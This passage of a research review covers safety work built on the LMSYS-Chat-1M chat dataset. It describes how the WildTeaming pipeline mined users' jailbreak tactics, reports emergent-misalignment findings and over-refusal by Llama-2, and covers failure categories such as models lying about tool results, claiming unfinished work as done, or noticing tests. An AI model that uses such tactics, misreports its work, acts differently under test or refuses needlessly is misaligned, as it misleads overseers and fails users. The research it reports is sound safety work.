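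Adjusting for topic would probably not make the collections comparable. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to identify which dataset a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. Its accuracy in distinguishing WildChat from LMSYS-Chat-1M was 78.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers then selected conversations so that the two datasets matched in topic, type of task, the way users followed up, and length. Accuracy was still 74.9%. Measuring how far the LMSYS users differ from ordinary ones would require comparing the dataset with production traffic, which only the companies can see.

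### No full rerun

Nobody appears to have published the results of running a current classifier on all one million conversations. Zhao and colleagues rescored 1,000 examples. Schneider and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues used the 2023 tags, and only for English. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian included the whole dataset in their study of jailbreaks and also used the 2023 tags. They scored most of their other collections with Detoxify, so their comparisons between collections mix two classifiers.

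Rerunning the check would mean scoring about four million messages. OpenAI's current moderation API has a newer category for advice on committing crimes, so it would probably flag some conversations that the older version did not. It might also remove some of the original flags.

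## What safety researchers have done with the conversations

### Training moderation models

Zheng and colleagues used the flagged messages to train their own moderation model. They had seen the OpenAI API miss too much, and they expected some developers would not want to send users' messages to an outside company.

They started from Vicuna-7B, a smaller version of the chatbot on their site. For each of the API's five categories they took the top 1,000 flagged messages, and they added 1,000 normal messages chosen at random. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each message, and Vicuna learned to write such explanations itself. Another 3,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online made the training data more varied. (Only 863 conversations in the dataset have a self-harm flag, so some of the thousand self-harm messages must come from the same conversation.)

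The researchers then tested several models on 110 messages they had picked and labelled by hand, 25 of them harmless. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall. It equals 1 for a perfect classifier and is low if either precision or recall is low. They also tested some of the models with one worked example in the prompt.

| Model | F1 without an example | F1 with one example |
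|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B after moderation training | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI moderation API, version 006 | 0.36 | – |
| Vicuna-7B before moderation training | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Claude-2 (refused some of the tasks) | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat (refused nearly all of them) | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The API's low score of 0.36 comes from a test that the researchers built only from messages version 005 had failed to flag. Version 006 probably misses many of the same kinds of messages. The score is therefore weak evidence of the API's recall in general, and it doesn't show that GPT-4 would do better on the full million conversations.

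The comparison between the two Vicuna models is fairer, because nobody chose the messages to make either one fail. Training raised the score from 0.35 to 0.65. The model must have learned to do more than copy the API, since it trained on messages the API had caught and was tested on ones the API had missed. GPT-4's explanations may account for much of the improvement.

Lin and colleagues used ToxicChat, their hand-labelled messages from the Vicuna demo, to train RoBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era. They trained it on half of the messages, a few thousand, and tested it on the other half. It reached an F1 of 72.1 out of 100, against 20.6 for the OpenAI API. The same model reached only 42.7 when trained on six older toxicity datasets combined, which had more examples but drew mostly on social media and similar sources.

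The training and test messages came from the same two weeks on the same website. The researchers split them at random, so copies of one jailbreak template could have ended up in both sets. This might be why the classifier caught 83.5% of jailbreaks but only 68.7% of toxic messages overall. It would probably do worse on another site, or on the same site a few months later.

### Mining the conversations for jailbreak tactics

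*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, two other universities and the Allen Institute for AI, uses real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat as a source of jailbreak tactics. Most earlier work had relied on paid testers or on software that searches for attacks. In these conversations, users had tried to get past models' safeguards without being asked to.

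The pipeline, called WildTeaming, works like this:

1. The researchers take every single-turn conversation in which the OpenAI API flagged the prompt or the answer.
2. They give the prompts to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and keep those that draw a harmful answer, as judged by Meta's Llama Guard classifier. This is meant to remove blunt requests that even a lightly trained model refuses.
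3. They read about 200 of the remaining prompts and define 35 tactics.
4. GPT-4 goes through all the prompts, separates the underlying request from its disguise, and labels the tactics, including new ones.
5. Software groups tactics with similar definitions into clusters.

GPT-4 found 43,220 uses of a tactic in 7,873 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, or 5.5 per prompt. These uses form 2,526 clusters. In another 8,981 prompts from WildChat, the tactics form 3,903 clusters, and the two datasets combined have 5,688 clusters. Some tactics rely on style or format, and others invent a context for the request.

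The 2,526 clusters are based on GPT-4's descriptions, so they could include distinctions that no user had in mind. The researchers call the real conversations the richest source of tactics they examined, but that is partly because they used so many conversations. A collection of 666 known jailbreak templates yielded 510 clusters, more per prompt than the conversations did.

The first step also misses conversations in which a disguise kept the API from flagging either the request or the answer. The researchers knew that the API misses subtle prompts, so they also accepted conversations in which only the answer was flagged. This helps when the answer is explicit, but less when it is calm advice on committing a crime. Attacks that build up over several messages are missing too, because the pipeline uses only single-turn conversations.

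WildTeaming counted more than five tactics per prompt, while Creo and Castro Fernandez found that jailbreaks are no more complex than ordinary conversations. These findings seem to conflict because the two works define "jailbreak" differently. Creo and Castro Fernandez counted a successful jailbreak whenever both the user's and the model's text scored above 0.5 for toxicity, whatever the user intended. A plain request for erotica that Vicuna granted would qualify, while a well-disguised request would count as normal. Their result therefore describes toxic conversations in general more than the skill of people who write jailbreaks.

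### Training a model on the tactics

The researchers used these tactics from real users to build WildJailbreak, a training set of 262,000 synthetic prompts with answers. GPT-4 first wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests and as many harmless ones that superficially resemble them. Language models then rewrote requests of both kinds using the tactics, applying two to seven to each harmful request. This produced 82,728 disguised harmful requests and 78,706 harmless ones that look like jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, refusing the harmful requests and helping with the others.

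To test it, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples without refusals and 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, then compared it with models trained on other mixtures. The first three columns of results show how often each model complied with harmful requests, and the last column shows how often it refused harmless ones.

| Training data | Plain harmful requests | Known jailbreak templates | New disguised requests | Harmless requests that look like jailbreaks |
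|---|---|---|---|---|
| General examples without refusals | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| General examples with their original refusals | 20.8% | 49.7% | 60.4% | 1.6% |
| Without refusals, plus WildJailbreak | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Without refusals, plus only WildJailbreak's harmful requests | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |

Training on WildJailbreak made the model much safer without making it refuse more harmless requests than the original mixture did. It also had little effect on the model's general ability. The score on one benchmark of ordinary instructions was 74.6, compared with 75.9 for the mixture without refusals, and the score on another rose. The harmless examples were essential, because without them the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked suspicious.

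The 1.7% is the least impressive of these numbers because the same pipeline generated both the training and test prompts. The known templates are a harder test, and the model still complied 14% of the time.

### Refusals and model internals, 2025 and 2026

Researchers kept using the dataset after its models became obsolete. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies how models refuse, using 200 unsafe requests drawn from the dataset and an existing safety benchmark. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) asked what users do after a refusal.

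Developers can't easily run an experiment to measure how a refusal affects what users do next, because they would have to deliberately answer requests that their models should refuse. Kireyev instead used the randomness of language models, which can refuse a prompt once and answer a nearly identical one the next time. Comparing what users did after each response gives an estimate of the refusal's effect. The method needs near-identical prompts, so the repeated prompts that distort counts of flagged conversations are useful here.

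Kireyev applied this to 19 samples of conversations, nine from LMSYS-Chat-1M and ten from WildChat, and kept prompts that the moderation API scored above 0.01, a low threshold. Thirteen samples, including four from LMSYS-Chat-1M, allowed a precise estimate. In seven of the thirteen, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The Vicuna models had some of the larger effects. Kireyev found no effect for the original 13-billion-parameter Llama, which had no chat training.

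Llama-2-13B-chat refused 68% of these prompts, which left too few answers to include it in the comparison. This refusal rate helps explain why the API flagged so few of its answers in 2023. It also suggests that the model's safety record came with many needless refusals, because a score just above 0.01 is a very weak sign of harm.

The LMSYS results are less certain than those from WildChat. Users of the site could change the setting that controls a model's randomness, and the records don't include the value they chose. The records also don't identify users, so Kireyev could not fully account for one person sending the same prompt many times.

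Other researchers have used the conversations to study what happens inside models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI investigated why a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found ten features that strongly controlled this behaviour in GPT-4o. To interpret each feature, they looked at the text from web pages and LMSYS-Chat-1M that activated it most. In the chat data, three of the features were most active when users told the model to be sarcastic.

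The strongest of the ten features, which the team named "toxic persona", might help developers screen training data. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the team's test for malicious answers. Malicious answers appeared once 25% of the health-advice examples were bad, or 75% of the code examples. Wang and colleagues used synthetic training data, so the experiment does not show that the method would find harmful conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

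*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used the dataset as a sample of ordinary chat. The researchers had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the models' internal activity. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the models' usual helpful assistant. The differences between characters also accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activity on 18,777 answers sampled from LMSYS-Chat-1M, so they matter outside role-play too. Keeping two of the models from moving too far from the assistant character cut harmful answers to a separate set of jailbreaks by nearly 60% without making the models less capable.

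Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) made smaller use of the dataset in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They compared a base model with its chat version and found features linked to different reasons for refusing. When they repeated one of their main tests on LMSYS conversations, they saw the same trends. This kind of work needs varied, realistic text rather than a representative sample, so it matters little whether the 5% figure is right.

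### Can old conversations predict how new models fail?

Representativeness matters much more when researchers use old conversations to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI tested this in 2026 with WildChat rather than LMSYS-Chat-1M.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) test a new model on real conversations before its release. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next answer. Another model checks the answer for a fixed list of failures. The share of answers with a given failure is the predicted rate of that failure in production. After the release, the researchers run the same check on the model's production traffic and compare the actual rate with the prediction.

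Predictions based on recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for predictions based on 100,000 WildChat conversations. If a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 answers, an error of 2.44 times means predicting about 24 or about 4. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post that covers more models, reports a typical error of roughly three times. Single predictions can be much worse, and 95% of them fell within a factor of about 11.

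Estimates from WildChat conversations are accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to choose between two similar models. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll report that prediction errors were about 37 times larger for six categories linked to agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, than for the other categories. The six include lying about what a tool returned and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. Sheahan and Carroll also give an average error of 3.6 times for all eight misalignment categories, six of which are agentic, so the two figures must average the errors differently. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, which give a model few chances to fail in these ways.

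Difficult test prompts also did not predict changes in production behavior well. OpenAI regularly tests models on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The production rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. These tests predicted the direction of the change in seven of those cases, while simulation with recent traffic did so in twelve. The 2023 test with 50 jailbreak conversations probably has the same weakness.

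Williams and colleagues also published actual failure rates per 100,000 answers from ChatGPT's production traffic between August 2025 and March 2026. Outsiders rarely see such data.

| Disallowed content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
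| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

For GPT-5.4, the rates for all 11 categories of disallowed content add up to about 312 per 100,000 answers, so at most about 0.3% of its answers contained any. In the LMSYS sample that Zhao and colleagues rescored, the API flagged 4.12% of answers, more than ten times that rate.

Most of that gap isn't evidence of a difference between the users. OpenAI counted only content that its rules forbid, while the API flags all erotica. GPT-5.4 has also had extensive safety training, whereas Vicuna had none. Because the rates measure what the model wrote, they would stay low even if ChatGPT's users asked for erotica as often as visitors to the LMSYS site did. The production sample also leaves out business accounts, as well as the Temporary Chats that people may well prefer for requests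 they find embarrassing.

The same method might work with LMSYS-Chat-1M, and Zheng and colleagues suggested in 2023 that researchers could have other models answer its prompts again. The new model would write only the last answer, so earlier answers from obsolete models would stay in the conversation and could influence it. There would be few of these, since the average conversation has only two prompts. But OpenAI used WildChat to predict failures in ChatGPT, and WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models. Most people in LMSYS-Chat-1M were trying out Vicuna, and the API flagged their messages about half as often as those in WildChat. The predictions might be off by a factor of three or considerably more, and checking would require private production data. Agentic failures would almost certainly be as hard to predict as with WildChat, since these conversations also date from before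 chatbots routinely used tools.

A model may also behave differently if a conversation looks like a test to it. Williams and colleagues found that a detector built on GPT-5.2 misclassified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests. Many of these came from users informally trying out what the model could do. Much of LMSYS-Chat-1M consists of similar conversations, so they might look like tests to a new model more often than production conversations would.
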